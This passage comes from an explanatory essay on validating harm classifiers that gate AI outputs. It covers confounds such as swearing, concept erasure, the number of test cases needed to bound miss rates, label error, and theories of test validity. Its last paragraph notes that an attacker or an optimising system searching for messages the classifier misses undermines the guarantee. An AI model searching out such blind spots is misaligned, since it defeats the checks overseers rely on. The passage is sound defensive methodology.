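| Threat | 98% | 60% |
| No threat | 25% | 1% |

If 95% of the threats in an ordinary test set contain swearing, this predicate will catch 96% of all the threats and look very good. But the table shows that it misses 40% of polite threats.

People should check the matched messages, especially if a language model wrote them. Li and colleagues had a model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. For the 150 prompts in the final set, the intended level of harm correlated only 0.59 with people's ratings. That is enough to produce a varied collection, but many individual pairs will not differ in harm as intended.

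Changing the text tests the whole classifier. Concept erasure instead changes the network's internal activations, by removing the information about a rival. The simplest method compares the average activations for messages with and without swearing. If δ is the difference between the two averages, the developer replaces each list of activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − [(*h* · δ) / (δ · δ)] δ

This removes the part of *h* that lies along δ, so the two groups have the same average. A linear classifier trained on *h*′ in the usual way can then detect swearing no better than one that ignores the activations. The developer runs the rest of the network on *h*′ and counts how many "threatening" verdicts change. If many do, the predicate was probably using information about swearing.

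Erasure can make a predicate seem more or less dependent on swearing than it is. If threats in the sample contain more swearing than other messages do, δ also points partly towards threats, and removing it removes some of the evidence the predicate should use. The developer can reduce this problem by computing δ from the matched messages, where threats are equally common in both groups. Removing a random direction for comparison shows how many verdicts change when the network loses arbitrary information. The network may also store information about swearing in a more complicated form that survives the erasure, so unchanged verdicts are weaker evidence than changed ones.

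The developer also needs to test interventions on the predicate inside the system that uses it. If other components receive the raw score, it is also worth estimating how much they could learn from it about other things, such as the sender's dialect.

### How many cases a guarantee needs

The last step is to bound the miss rate, and here the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a predicate misses a fraction *p* of harmful cases. The probability that it misses none of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

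(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

With no misses in 300 cases, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1%. A bound of one in a million requires about three million cases with no misses. With one miss in *n* cases, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs about 4.7 million cases for the same guarantee.

The test cases have to be harmful, because harmless ones provide no evidence about misses. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 30 billion outputs to contain three million harmful ones. But a system in which harm is that rare may not need such a low miss rate. If the predicate misses 1% of harmful outputs, only one output in a million is both harmful and missed, and 300 harmful cases are enough to support a 1% miss rate. The developer then also needs a trustworthy estimate of how rare harm is, and selection by a task score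 can raise both the rate of harm and the miss rate.

Labelling three million cases would be expensive, but a large AI company could afford it. The median rater in the DICES project took two minutes per conversation. At that rate, three reviewers per case would need 300,000 hours in total, which would cost $4.5 million at the $15 an hour that Li and colleagues paid.

Making the cases independent is much harder. If a language model writes 10,000 variations on each of 300 scenarios, the test has three million cases, but the predicate may treat all the variations on a scenario alike. The test then contains little more information than 300 independent cases, and the justified bound is about 1%.

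The error rate of the labels also has to be far below the bound. Suppose reviewers overlook one harmful case in a thousand, and the classifier overlooks the same ones because it learned from similar reviewers. The reviewers left those cases out of the harmful test set, so the classifier can pass all three million tests with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a thousand times the bound. Researchers find too much disagreement on safety labels for anyone to verify a rate of one in a million against ordinary human judgement. Such a rate might be verifiable for a property with a nearly mechanical definition, such as whether a message contains a sequence from a list.

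### Exclusive meaning and validity for a use

Even with perfect labels, these tests could not establish that a predicate tracks only the property it is named after, because that claim covers every rival property and every possible input. Matched pairs and erasure can test unusual inputs, but only for rivals that somebody has listed, and usually one at a time. Random sampling bounds the total error from all rivals, including those nobody has thought of, but only for inputs like those in the sample. Neither approach would detect an unlisted rival that differs from the named property only on unsampled inputs, as Goodman's "grue" differs from "green".

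The problem looks even worse under a strict view of validity, which Stewart and colleagues take from Denny Borsboom and others (2004). On this view, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. By the causal definition, harm happens after somebody has read a message and acted on it, so it can't cause the score that a classifier gave the message beforehand. A harm classifier could then at best be a valid measure of some property of the text, such as whether it breaks a policy or is likely to lead to harm.

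In 2013, the psychologist Michael Kane defended a more practical approach, in which people validate a particular interpretation and use of a score rather than the test itself. A bathroom scale also registers a heavy coat, but that doesn't matter if everyone takes their coat off first. A developer could claim that a classifier misses at most 1% of threats, as defined in version 3 of the policy, in English messages to a customer-service chatbot. Testing it on 300 independent, correctly labelled threats from that service could support this claim at 95% confidence if it caught them all, whatever else the score responds to. A verifier can then use the 1% limit as an explicit assumption, and outsiders can check it by repeating the test.

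This is a good reply for a gate on ordinary traffic, where the developer can keep sampling and notice when the messages change. It is less convincing when an attacker or an optimising system is searching for messages that the classifier misses, because the search changes the distribution the claim depends on. The developer would then have to include that attacker or system in the stated use and test the predicate on the messages it produces.
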